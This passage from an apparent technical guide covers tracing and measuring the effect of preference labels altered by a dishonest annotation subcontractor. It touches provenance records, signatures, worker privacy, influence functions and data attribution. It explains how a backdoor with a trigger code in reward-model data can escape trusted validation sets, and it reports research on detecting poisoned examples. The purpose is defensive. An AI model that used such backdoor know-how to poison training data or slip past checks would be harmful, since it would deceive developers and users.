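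When a worker rents someone else's account, the pseudonym in the record belongs to the account's owner, who may never have seen the labels. One dishonest worker who rents six accounts appears in the records as six people. Session data can help, because accounts that share a device or a payout address are probably used by the same person, and the developer can treat them as one worker.

The employer field can also mislead. According to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive*, big technology companies usually don't disclose which data firms they use, and prime vendors can be just as secretive about their own suppliers. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* covers an affiliate called Smart Ecosystem and several contributor platforms, including Outlier and Remotasks, so "Scale AI" in the employer field could mean any of them. A vendor that fears its customer will hire a subcontractor directly can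 use a code instead of the subcontractor's name. As long as V always writes "Sub-14" for S, the query works, and V has to reveal the name only after an incident.

Merging several votes into one label can remove the workers from the record. The final label's record should list the votes behind it, or the query will find S's votes but not the training example they produced. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) describes MultiPref as one of the few public datasets that identify annotators. Each comparison in MultiPref was judged by four of its 227 annotators.

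Ferrara and his co-authors also worked out what such identities can reveal. They assume that an annotator's sense of how good an answer is includes a personal bias, θ, towards some feature such as length:

perceived score = r(prompt, answer) + θ × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

They prove that the votes determine how much more one annotator favors the feature than another does, but not how much the annotators all favor it. If every annotator's preference for the feature (θ) rises by the same amount and the feature's true value falls by that amount, every vote is as likely as before. Individual votes could therefore expose one worker at S who favors long answers more than the others do, but not a bias that the whole pool shares.

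The proof also requires annotators to be linked through pairs they judged in common. If only S's workers judge S's pairs, no one can tell from the votes how S differs from the rest of V. V could fix this by sending a small share of S's pairs to other workers too.

Developers sometimes lose track of who supplied a label when they remove duplicates. Suppose the compromised vendor and a trusted vendor deliver the same demonstration, and the developer's software deletes one copy. Whichever copy remains, if it carries only the compromised vendor's record, the developer may later discard a good example without knowing that the trusted vendor also supplied it. The remaining copy should therefore carry both label IDs.

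Demonstrations are harder to trace once they have been rewritten, and developers often have a model clean up or rephrase them before training. The new text has a new hash, so the query won't find it unless its record includes the original ID.

The suspect, S, may also keep the records itself, and could then backdate an entry or assign an altered pair to a worker at another firm. A careless vendor may expose its records to outsiders. Ticong describes openly shared Scale AI documents, some of which listed workers' email addresses and suspicions of cheating.

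A developer can trace labels more easily if the labeling happens on its own platform, because it logs the accounts, sessions and edits itself. It still depends on the vendor to identify the person behind each account. When the work happens elsewhere, the developer should copy the records with every delivery, before anyone has a reason to change them.

### What signatures and logs can prove

A digital signature makes tampering with a label easier to detect. The signer's software computes a hash of the label and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact label. If an intruder later changes the label, the check fails.

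An append-only log makes changes to past records detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry also changes every hash that follows. V could still rewrite the log from that point on, but a developer that already holds a copy of the latest hash would see that the new log doesn't match.

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends both methods. The guidance explicitly covers data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The agencies recommend that the original data be signed and that whoever makes a revision sign it. They also recommend storing each lasting change as a new entry, which would solve the rewriting problem. Under the guidance, the developer should check the database's certificate before each training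 run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

After the Mercor breach, a customer that had stored a hash of every label on delivery could have checked for later changes without keeping a full clean copy. The hashes of 200,000 pairs take up 6.4 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

Signatures are good protection against an intruder who changes finished labels, but almost no protection against a dishonest labeler. If a worker at S marks the dangerous ibuprofen answer as better and signs that choice, the label is false but the signature is valid. The agencies make the same point about content credentials, a type of signed metadata for media files, which can't show whether the content is true.

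They also can't show who was at the keyboard. A rented account comes with its owner's signing key, and a thief can steal a key as easily as a password. If S never records that a second worker edited a label, the log won't show the edit, and every hash in it will still match.

### What standards and rules require

Most current standards describe whole datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for listing software components and now cover datasets too. SPDX has fields for a dataset's size, its known biases, and how it was collected and processed, and CycloneDX has fields for its owner and custodian. A developer could use either to record that V supplied a set of preference pairs, but neither has a standard field for the worker or subcontractor behind each pair.

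Croissant, a dataset format from the industry group MLCommons, comes closer to tying each label to its maker. It describes a dataset's columns, and an extension covers the annotation platform, the number of annotations per item and the annotators' demographics. A developer could add a column for worker pseudonyms, but Croissant doesn't require one.

The standards body OASIS is working on a general format for data provenance. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presented a draft dated May 7, 2026, with comments due by June 12. Bobbit, who co-chairs the OASIS committee, writes in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* that companies need to know who is responsible for their data, what has happened to it and how it is being used. The same questions apply to tracing labels, but OASIS set out to tag data "down to database, table, and column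 levels". S's pairs are rows, so a tag on the column of marks could name V as the supplier but wouldn't separate S's 6,000 marks from the other 24,000.

The NSA and its partners come closest to what tracing needs, since they want a signature from each person who revises the data. Their guidance is voluntary, though, and doesn't list the fields to record for each label. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material, but V could have honestly signed such a certificate until someone discovered what S had done.

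The EU AI Act legally requires AI providers to document their training data, but not to record who made each label. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document the type and provenance of their training data, how they obtained, selected and curated it, and the number of data points. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Documentation for high-risk systems must include labeling procedures.

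A developer could follow all these standards and rules and still be unable to find S's pairs. For now, the contract with V is the best place to demand per-label records. The developer can write the eight fields into it and refuse any delivery in which they are blank.

### Workers' privacy

The strongest objection to such records is that they track workers in detail, showing when each person logged in, how long each task took and how often a reviewer disagreed with their labels. A vendor could use this information to cut pay or drop workers without explanation, and most are contractors with little protection.

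In a related dispute, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on October 27, 2026, with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints were filed under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and concern Scale's AI training platform, Outlier. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that the complaints accuse Outlier of letting advertising and analytics trackers run while people worked, making workers repeat biometric identity checks and ignoring workers' requests for their own data. No regulator has ruled on the complaints, and Scale calls them unfounded.

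Scale says it needs verification and monitoring to prevent fraud, protect its clients' secrets and pay people correctly (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). The spam and the rented accounts suggest the fraud problem is real. But tracing labels doesn't require most of the data in dispute, and none of the eight fields requires a TikTok or Facebook tracker.

Screen monitoring contributes little to tracing. On monitored projects, Outlier's tool captures the screen about once a minute, and Scale says it normally deletes the images after seven days and any video after 90. If a developer discovers a compromise six months later, the recordings will usually be gone. They may help catch a worker who pastes in a chatbot's answers that week, but tracing old labels requires the attribution record, which is much smaller and has to be kept much longer.

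Even that record is personal data if someone can link it to a worker, and storing it with identity documents makes a vendor a tempting target for attackers. According to The Next Web, the data stolen from Mercor may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

One answer is to use pseudonyms and leave the key with an outside escrow agent, such as an audit firm. The agent checks a worker's identity once and computes the pseudonym:

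pseudonym = keyed hash(secret key, identity number)

V and the developer store only the result. The hash must use a secret key because there are at most a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers. A thief could compute an ordinary hash of every one in minutes and look up the match, but with a keyed hash the thief would also need the agent's key.

Tracing rarely requires a labeler's name. To remove all of W-3071's labels, the developer only has to know that the same person made them. If it suspects that W-3071 also worked for another vendor, it can ask the agent whether two pseudonyms belong to one person, and the agent can answer yes or no. The agent should use a different key for each vendor and compare pseudonyms only after a documented incident. Otherwise the companies could build a shared blacklist of labelers.

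The records could also help workers who request their personal data. One of noyb's complaints is that Scale doesn't answer such requests. A vendor that can find all of W-3071's labels for an investigation can also find them when W-3071 asks.

Even with escrow, pseudonymous records are still personal data for anyone who can reverse the pseudonyms, and a long demonstration on a rare medical specialty may identify its author without any key. Append-only logs are also hard to reconcile with a worker's right to have data erased, so the vendor should store identities outside the log, where it or the escrow agent can delete them without breaking the chain of hashes.

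The rented account remains the hardest case, because the agent would have verified the account's owner and not the person doing the work. Catching that person might take repeated face scans, which noyb is challenging. For most labels, it seems better to accept that some pseudonyms will be wrong and rely on the subcontractor field. A developer that knows which 6,000 pairs came from S can remove them all without knowing who labeled each one.

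## How much a vendor's data changed the model

Once the developer has a list of S's 6,000 pairs, it can measure what difference they made. It needs a set of trusted pairs and something to measure on them, such as how often the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. The group influence of S's pairs is then a difference between two models:

group influence = result for the model trained with the group − result for the model trained without it

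The second model is called a counterfactual. As *GUDA* (2026) explains for image generators, the term here refers only to a comparison between training with and without a group, not to what caused any single output.

A group's size is an unreliable guide to its influence on a model, and its error rate can be too. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that, in a language dataset of 392,702 examples written by crowdworkers, the number of examples a worker contributed didn't predict that worker's influence on the model's test performance. In a second dataset, about chemicals and diseases, short rules labeled the examples. More accurate rules didn't have more influence, but rules that labeled more examples did. This was at least partly because each rule either always answered yes or always answered no, so removing one that labeled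 many examples changed the balance between the two answers.

Data can also have a large influence without being harmful. The best vendor's labels may have the largest influence, and deleting them would make the model worse. A group can help on one measure and hurt on another. Some of the crowdworkers improved the model on certain genres of text and made it worse on others.

S's 4,000 sound pairs could improve the reward model while its 2,000 altered ones damage it, leaving a net influence close to zero. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) show this kind of offsetting in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They split a random tenth of a set of handwritten digits into two clusters, and for several digits the clusters had opposite estimated effects on the model's errors. If the records identify S's workers, the developer should therefore also measure each worker's pairs separately.

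### Retraining without S's pairs

The most direct test is to retrain the reward model without the group of pairs. Comparing one run with the pairs to one run without them isn't enough, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so even two runs on identical data produce different models. A number called the seed determines these choices. The developer should train with and without the pairs on several seeds and check whether removing the pairs changes the result more than changing the seed does.

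It also needs a control, since removing any 6,000 pairs leaves less data to learn from. A third set of runs can leave out 6,000 randomly chosen pairs from other vendors. Suppose the reward model's accuracy on 2,000 trusted medical pairs comes out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Seed | All 200,000 pairs | Without S's 6,000 | Without 6,000 random others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.7% | 81.0% |
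| 2 | 80.6% | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 83.1% | 81.3% |
| 4 | 80.9% | 82.2% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 80.8% | 82.2% | 81.0% |
| Average | 81.0% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

When only the seed changes, accuracy ranges from 80.6% to 81.5%. Without S's pairs, the lowest accuracy in any run is 82.2%. The group influence of S's pairs is 81.0 − 82.5, or −1.5 points, far more than seed variation would produce. Removing random pairs lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, well within the variation between seeds.

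If the first two sets of models differ by only 0.2 points on general questions, S's pairs may still have had an effect there. With five runs per set and this much variation between seeds, a difference of less than about half a point could easily be chance. Twenty runs per set would lower that threshold to about a quarter of a point.

The averages show how S's pairs affect reward models trained this way, but not exactly how they affected the one the developer used. To find that out, the developer can use the log of training batches to repeat the original run with the same seed and batches, but give S's pairs a weight of zero. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this single-model attribution. A single comparison can still mislead, because in many standard training setups a tiny change in the data can change the outcome erratically.

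Training a reward model usually takes much less compute than training the chatbot it is used to train, so fifteen runs may be feasible. But a developer comparing forty subcontractors would need another five runs for each one.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), it is a classical technique from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang brought into deep learning in 2017. The derivation takes four steps:

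1. Training looks for the weights, θ, at which the average loss over all *n* pairs is lowest. At that point the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each weight) is zero.
2. Now let pair *i* count slightly more, by an amount ε. Its own gradient, g_i, is usually not zero, so the lowest point moves.
3. The Hessian, H, describes how the average loss curves around the lowest point. If the weights move by a small amount Δθ, the slope changes by H × Δθ. The new lowest point is where H × Δθ + ε × g_i = 0, which gives Δθ = −ε × H⁻¹ × g_i.
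4. The loss on the trusted pairs, known as the validation set, changes by its own gradient, g_val, multiplied by that movement. Dividing by ε gives the pair's score.

score_i = −g_val · H⁻¹ · g_i

A positive score means the pair raises the validation loss. Each pair originally has a weight of 1/*n*, so its estimated influence on the validation loss is its score divided by *n*. The standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores divided by *n*.

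For a preference pair, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the marked answer's chance of winning. Its gradient is −(1 − *p*) times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' scores, so the formula becomes:

score_i = (1 − p_i) × g_val · H⁻¹ · [gradient of r(prompt, winner) − gradient of r(prompt, loser)]

Suppose a reward model has a single weight, θ, and scores an answer θ if it contains a warning and 0 if it doesn't. Each of the 200,000 training pairs compares an answer that has a warning with one that doesn't, and labelers preferred the one with the warning in 140,000 pairs. Training sets θ so that the model gives the answer with the warning a 70% chance of being preferred.

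A mark against the warning then has a *p* of 0.3, so it pushes θ down with a strength of 0.7. The curvature is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If every validation pair favors the warning, g_val is −0.3, and the mark's score is 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.21, or 1. Removing 2,000 such marks should therefore lower the validation loss by 2,000 / 200,000, or 0.01. Retraining without them lowers it by 0.01005. For 40,000 marks, the estimate is 0.20 and retraining gives 0.223, because the formula is linear in the number of marks removed and the real effect grows faster.

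The gradient of a training pair gives the direction and size of the change that the pair makes to the model. Labels against the warning have a lower probability under the model, so they change it more than labels for the warning do.

The Hessian reflects how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. If most of the other pairs had no warning in either answer, the curvature would be lower and the same gradient would move θ further. In a real reward model, the same is true of any topic or phrase that appears in few other pairs.

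The validation set determines what counts as harm. If half of its marks went against the warning, g_val would be 0.2, and the same mark would score −0.67 and look helpful. If both answers in every validation pair contained a warning, g_val would be zero, and so would the score of every training pair, however much that pair had changed the model.

### A test on real preference data

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta. They trained it on 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful answer. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers. In another they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then checked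 whether the flipped pairs got higher scores than the rest.

Even with LoRA, the model had 42 million trainable weights, so its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. Min and colleagues used DataInf, an approximation that replaces the inverse Hessian with products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then took 92.3 seconds. Without compression, DataInf took 28.8 hours.

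The influence scores reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing would give 0.5. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores also caught more flipped pairs than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

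Min and colleagues also scored the original dataset, with no labels flipped. People who checked the 100 pairs scored as most harmful judged 47 of the labels wrong, 38 right and 15 a tie. Among 100 random pairs, they judged 13 wrong. The scores help to find bad labels, but a developer that deleted every flagged pair would also lose many correctly labeled ones.

The results depended heavily on the validation set. The set for length bias consisted of 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was both short and helpful. As few as 50 such pairs worked well, but the AUC fell to 0.620 with pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2. Min and colleagues chose the pairs to match the bias they were looking for, but a developer investigating S may not know which bias to look for.

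The tests also measured something slightly different from what the developer needs. The AUC shows how well the scores rank pairs, not whether a group's scores add up to its real effect. Retraining after flipping the labels of the pairs that looked most harmful did improve accuracy on the validation sets, which is good evidence that the scores point in the right direction, but not that their size is right.

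Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) got much worse results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a small dataset in which about 8% of the examples were harmful, then looked for the training example with the most influence on each harmful test answer. The example DataInf picked was harmful only 7.3% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples picked a harmful one 97.7% of the time.

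The different setups may explain much of the disagreement. Min and colleagues averaged over a whole validation set, which smooths out errors, while Li and colleagues traced one test answer at a time. A developer measuring a vendor's overall effect is closer to Min and colleagues' setup. But Li and colleagues' explanations for the failure apply to both setups: the Hessian is only approximated, fine-tuning may stop before the loss reaches its lowest point, and a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behavior.

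### Why the scores of a coordinated group don't add up

Adding up scores assumes that removing a pair has the same effect whether or not the others stay, which is a bad assumption for a coordinated group. If 2,000 altered pairs all favor the same odd phrase, removing one changes almost nothing, because the model still learns to favor the phrase from the other 1,999. Each pair therefore gets a tiny score and the sum is small, even though removing all 2,000 would remove everything the model learned that preference from.

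Koh and colleagues worked out the simplest case, in which the group consists of identical copies of one example and the model is a simple classifier. A more accurate approximation than the influence function gives:

effect of removing the group ≈ sum of the individual estimates / (1 − s)

Here *s* is the share of the curvature in the direction of the group's push that comes from the group itself. If the share is 1%, the sum is about 1% too low. At 80%, the effect is five times the sum, and at 99%, a hundred times. A dishonest group that teaches the model something found nowhere else in the data will have a high share. For more varied groups, Koh and colleagues also proved that the sum can be zero even when this better approximation gives a large effect.

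On real data, the sums were more accurate than the theory suggests. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained without each group. The sums mostly ranked the groups in the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, but they were usually too small. All the models were logistic regressions, which are far simpler than a language model.

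Later tests were less encouraging for groups of similar examples. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) retrained small models on six tasks, leaving such groups out of the training data. On the harder tasks, the rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects of removal fell to nearly zero. They added a correction for each pair of examples in a group, based on whether both push the measured loss in the same direction. The correction improved the correlation on all six tasks, by up to 0.67.

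The scores were also used to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B. A model trained on the examples with the highest individual scores averaged 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for one trained on a random selection of the same size. With the correction, the average was 66.9. The examples with the highest individual scores had resembled each other and together added little.

Choi and colleagues handle effects that cancel each other out by splitting a group into clusters and giving each cluster its own weight in the estimate. On a task of telling dogs from fish, this raised the share of variation explained by the estimates from 89% to 94.5%. But they checked their estimates against a mathematical stand-in for retraining that penalizes large changes to the model, so the gain might differ with real retraining.

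For S's pairs, the developer can reasonably use summed scores to decide which groups to leave out first when retraining, but it shouldn't conclude from a small sum that the effect was small.

### Deep networks and newer methods

The formula assumes that training reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of deep networks. Their loss has flat directions, in which H has no usable inverse, and directions that curve downward. Researchers usually add a constant to the curvature to make the calculation possible, but this also changes the answer.

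*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image networks but often wrong for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Accuracy also depended on training settings and the choice of test image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues replied that the cause of the fragility was still unclear and re-examined how researchers check the estimates. Such checks are difficult because retrained models also vary at random, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

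The standard formula can be inaccurate for shallow models too. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that it underestimates the effect of removing examples even in logistic regression when the model has about as many weights as training examples, or more. When they added a mislabeled image to a training set, the formula underestimated the image's effect on the model. Their correction, which rescales each example's estimate much as Koh and colleagues' formula rescales a group's, was far more accurate. They also describe a simple way to poison data that a check based on the standard formula would miss but one based on theirs would detect. A large reward model has many more weights than training pairs, so the standard formula could well underestimate the effect of removing S's pairs too.

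*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended the calculation to models with up to 52 billion weights. Its approximation did about as well as methods that need much more compute to calculate the same formula, but that doesn't show that the formula's results match those of retraining.

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC starts from the final measurement and goes back through the training run one step at a time, computing how much each pair in each batch contributed. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in any pair's weight, without needing the Hessian or the assumption that training reached the lowest point. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, and retrained it, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the retrained models' losses, while older methods did no better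 than guessing.

MAGIC needs about three to five times as much computation as the training run for each number it predicts. That is a lot for thousands of test answers, but the average loss on a validation set is only one number, so a single calculation would score all 200,000 of S's pairs and give an estimate for every subcontractor. The developer would need to reproduce the original run exactly and might have to adjust the training method first, because MAGIC works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects on the model.

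In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to cover many test answers with less computation. On a small language model, MAGIC's predictions of the effect of removing 1% of the data had an average correlation of 0.995 with the results of retraining, but covering 500 answers took 500 calculations. Their best method used 100 calculations and reached 0.55, the highest of the lower-computation methods they compared. A developer that needs reliable numbers would do better to measure fewer things exactly.

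Even MAGIC assumes that the effects of individual examples add up linearly. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random examples, up to 20% of the data, and its predictions got worse as they removed more. S's altered pairs are only 1% of the dataset, but they may all push the model in the same direction, so MAGIC would probably be less accurate here than in those tests. The developer should confirm any important estimate by retraining.

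### From the reward model to the chatbot

The developer ultimately cares about the chatbot, and an effect on the reward model doesn't determine the effect on the chatbot. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an exact solution for the best balance between reward and distance from the starting model. It implies that for any two answers to a prompt:

odds of B over A = odds in the starting model × e^((r(B) − r(A)) / β)

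Suppose S's pairs raised the reward model's score for the dangerous ibuprofen answer, B, by 0.05 relative to A. The same error raises B's odds by about 11% with a β of 0.5, by 65% with a β of 0.1, and to about twelve times their original value with a β of 0.02.

The effect can also disappear. If S's pairs raise the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, the chatbot's choice between them won't change. If the starting model almost never gives answers like B, a slightly higher score may make no practical difference.

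Reinforcement learning can also make a small error in the reward model worse, because it favors whichever new answers the reward model overrates. A validation set of older answers may contain nothing like them, so the reward model can look accurate on it and still train the chatbot badly.

Min and colleagues measured only the reward model. To find the effect on the chatbot, the developer would have to train chatbots with both versions of the reward model, again with several seeds, and compare their answers. This takes much more computation. With direct preference optimization, the developer can apply the same tests to the chatbot.

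### Why a small influence doesn't clear the data

A developer that measures a small influence may conclude that S's pairs did little and can stay. That conclusion is often reasonable for careless work, but it can be badly wrong for a backdoor. Suppose all 2,000 altered pairs have the code "ref. 7714" in their prompts, and their marks favor answers without safety warnings. None of the trusted pairs contains the code. The case for keeping the data depends on four premises.

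Suppose the measurement is accurate, and the developer retrains with twenty seeds on each side and finds no difference on the trusted pairs.

**The trusted pairs don't cover every behavior that matters.** None of them contains the trigger code. The two sets of reward models differ only on prompts with that code, so training more seeds wouldn't reveal the difference on the trusted pairs. An influence function can miss the backdoor for the same reason. If the backdoor doesn't affect the loss on the trusted pairs, those pairs contribute nothing to g_val in the backdoor's direction, just as validation pairs with a warning in both answers gave every training pair a score of zero.

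Whether a small effect on the reward model stays small in the chatbot depends on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. If some of them contain the code, the reward model will reward the chatbot for leaving out warnings there. If none do, the chatbot may never learn the backdoor. The trusted pairs can't show which happened.

The harm can be large even when the average effect is small. If the developer tested a million real prompts and only one contained the trigger code, the average would barely move, but whoever planted the trigger can choose when to use it.

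Knowing the trigger would help less than one might expect. Li and colleagues included the trigger in the test prompts of their backdoor experiment. The example that DataInf ranked highest for Llama-2 contained the same trigger as the prompt 73% of the time when the training data had one trigger, but only 26% of the time when it had five.

The developer doesn't know the code, but it does have the pairs that contain it. It can therefore use S's own pairs as a test set and compare the loss on them for models trained with and without them, which Koh and colleagues call the change in self-loss. Some increase is normal, since models fit the examples they train on, so the developer should compare it with the increase for a random group:

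| Test set (invented numbers) | Average loss when trained with the group | Average loss when trained without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| S's 6,000 pairs | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 6,000 random pairs from other vendors | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

An increase this large suggests that S's pairs taught the reward model something that the other data didn't. The developer can read the pairs with the largest increases and look for what they have in common. An honest vendor with an unusual specialty could produce the same pattern, and the developer could still miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't visible in the text, so the test is better for raising suspicion about S than for clearing it.

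If S's workers were merely careless and the trusted pairs cover a broad range of topics, a small measured influence is a good reason not to rush to replace the model. If someone altered the labels deliberately, the developer shouldn't rely on that measurement. In both cases, a small influence also means that leaving S's pairs out of the next reward model would barely reduce its measurable quality, so there is little reason to keep using them.

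## Finding bad data from bad behavior when records are missing

Suppose that vendor V kept no usable records, so the developer can't list any of S's pairs. All it has is a symptom: users report that the chatbot no longer warns them about dangerous drug combinations. The developer can try to work backwards from that behavior to the labels that caused it, which researchers call training data attribution. The search has five steps:

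1. The developer collects prompts on which the chatbot leaves out a warning, with good answers to the same prompts for comparison. It sets some of the prompts aside for the final test.
2. It gives every training example a score for how much the example seems to have encouraged the behavior.
3. It removes or relabels the examples with the highest scores, usually trying several cutoffs.
4. It retrains from the checkpoint saved just before the suspect training.
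5. It measures the behavior on the prompts it set aside and compares the result with models retrained after removing the same number of random examples.

Random removal is again the control for the effect of having less data. In one experiment described below, deleting a random half of the data cut a model's rate of bad answers from 18.72% to 13.94%, even though the remaining half contained as large a share of bad examples as the full set.

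If the chatbot learned the behavior through reinforcement learning, the developer should search the reward model's training pairs for the ones that taught it to prefer answers without warnings.

### Four kinds of score

Gradient scores use the influence formula, with examples of the bad behavior in place of the trusted pairs. Several experiments below approximate the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC. Others skip the Hessian and compare the directions of two gradients.

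Activation scores use activations, the numbers a model computes internally while reading a text. Rosser and Lee, in a 2026 Alignment Forum post that compares all four kinds of score, measured how training had changed a model's activations on prompts that bring out a behavior. They then looked for training examples whose activations had changed in the same direction.

A probe is a direction in activation space that separates text showing the behavior from text that doesn't. Rosser and Lee found one by having a language model write answers that showed the behavior strongly and answers that showed its opposite, then fitting a simple classifier to the activations. They scored each training example by its position along that direction.

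The last kind of score comes from a judge, a language model that reads and rates each training example. The judge doesn't need access to the internals of the model being investigated. Rosser and Lee told their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to ignore the topic and look for habits of tone or reasoning that might indirectly encourage the behavior.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Most tests of these methods use bad data that the experimenters planted. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) instead traced an unintended behavior that appeared in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model from the research institute AllenAI, during direct preference optimization. The model refused harmful requests before that stage, but afterwards it often complied if the request ended with a formatting instruction. When they asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor in no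 more than 50 words, the earlier version never complied in 100 tries and the later version complied in 95. Without the word limit, both versions refused every time.

Xiao and Aranguri found 150 prompts that separated the two versions in this way and calculated:

b = average of [a(later version's answer) − a(earlier version's answer)]

score of a pair = cosine similarity between b and [a(winner) − a(loser)]

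Here a(…) is the earlier version's average activation as it processes an answer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In the highest-scoring pairs, the winning answer complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the losing answer refused.

Retraining without the 30,000 pairs that the probe scored highest, out of 378,000, led to 63% fewer harmful answers on 120 other prompts. Using a gradient score or a judge to choose the same number of pairs helped less, although both did better than the probe when the number removed was smallest. The model's scores for math and instruction following held up.

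Once Rosser and Lee had built the probe, scoring the whole dataset with it cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. These are small sums for an AI developer. Retraining cost more than any of the scoring methods in their experiments.

### Other successful searches

A gradient score can reflect the wording of an answer instead of what is wrong with it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended a weapon for revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard method traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The paper replaces the answer in the formula with a concept, such as a probe direction for "evil", and calculates each example's influence on how strongly the model activates that concept. This identified examples about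 oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

They tested the method on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. A language model rated models retrained without the highest-scoring examples as less evil than models retrained without the examples picked by standard influence functions. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the concept took 57 seconds per thousand examples instead of 1,170. It worked well when the bad data resembled the bad behavior, but sometimes failed completely when the two differed, as with wrong math solutions that made a model evil. The shortcut might therefore work for tracing missing medical warnings if the altered pairs are also medical.

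Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. A model trained on all of it had an evil score of about 2.3 out of 100. A model trained on only the 5% that the shortcut ranked safest scored 0.8 and was no worse at following instructions. The improvement is small because the data did little harm to begin with.

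In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues combined activations with gradients in a method called RepT. It records the model's activation at the end of the prompt and how that activation would have to change for the model to start producing the answer. It then scores training examples by how closely they match a bad answer on both. The researchers hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones. In each of the three models tested, on average at least 98 of the 100 highest-scoring examples were harmful.

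RepT did even better at finding backdoor examples. When 5% of the training examples contained the trigger "TY", more than 99 of its 100 highest-scoring examples were backdoor examples. None of the gradient methods found more than 10, and guessing would find 5. But the search started from answers the trigger had already caused, and every backdoor example had the same visible prefix. The test also didn't measure whether removing the backdoor examples fixed the model.

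Some earlier work on image classifiers did test whether removing the flagged data fixed the model. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) started from a single test image that a poisoned classifier had mislabeled. It calculated every training image's influence on that mistake, then gave the test image a random label, blurred or rotated it, and calculated the influence again. The influence of poisoned training images fell under nearly every change, while the influence of clean ones followed no clear pattern. Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, compared with three of the six for the next best methods.

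Δ-Influence also raised many false alarms. In one test, it caught all 125 poisoned images, but only 2.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Removing the flagged images therefore also removed about 4,200 clean ones, or 8% of the classifier's training data.

Δ-Influence was less reliable when the search started from a known poisoned training image instead of a mislabeled test image. In the attack tested this way, it worked on one dataset and failed completely on another. A developer who finds an altered label should first look for bad behavior the label may have caused, then start the search from that behavior.

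### Switching labels or deleting them

Many of the pairs that Xiao and Aranguri's probe ranked highest looked mislabeled, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, though the model did slightly worse on a math test.

A rough calculation shows when swapping makes sense. Count each sound mark as +1 and each altered mark as −1, and suppose the search flags *B* altered pairs and *G* sound ones:

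gain from deleting = B − G

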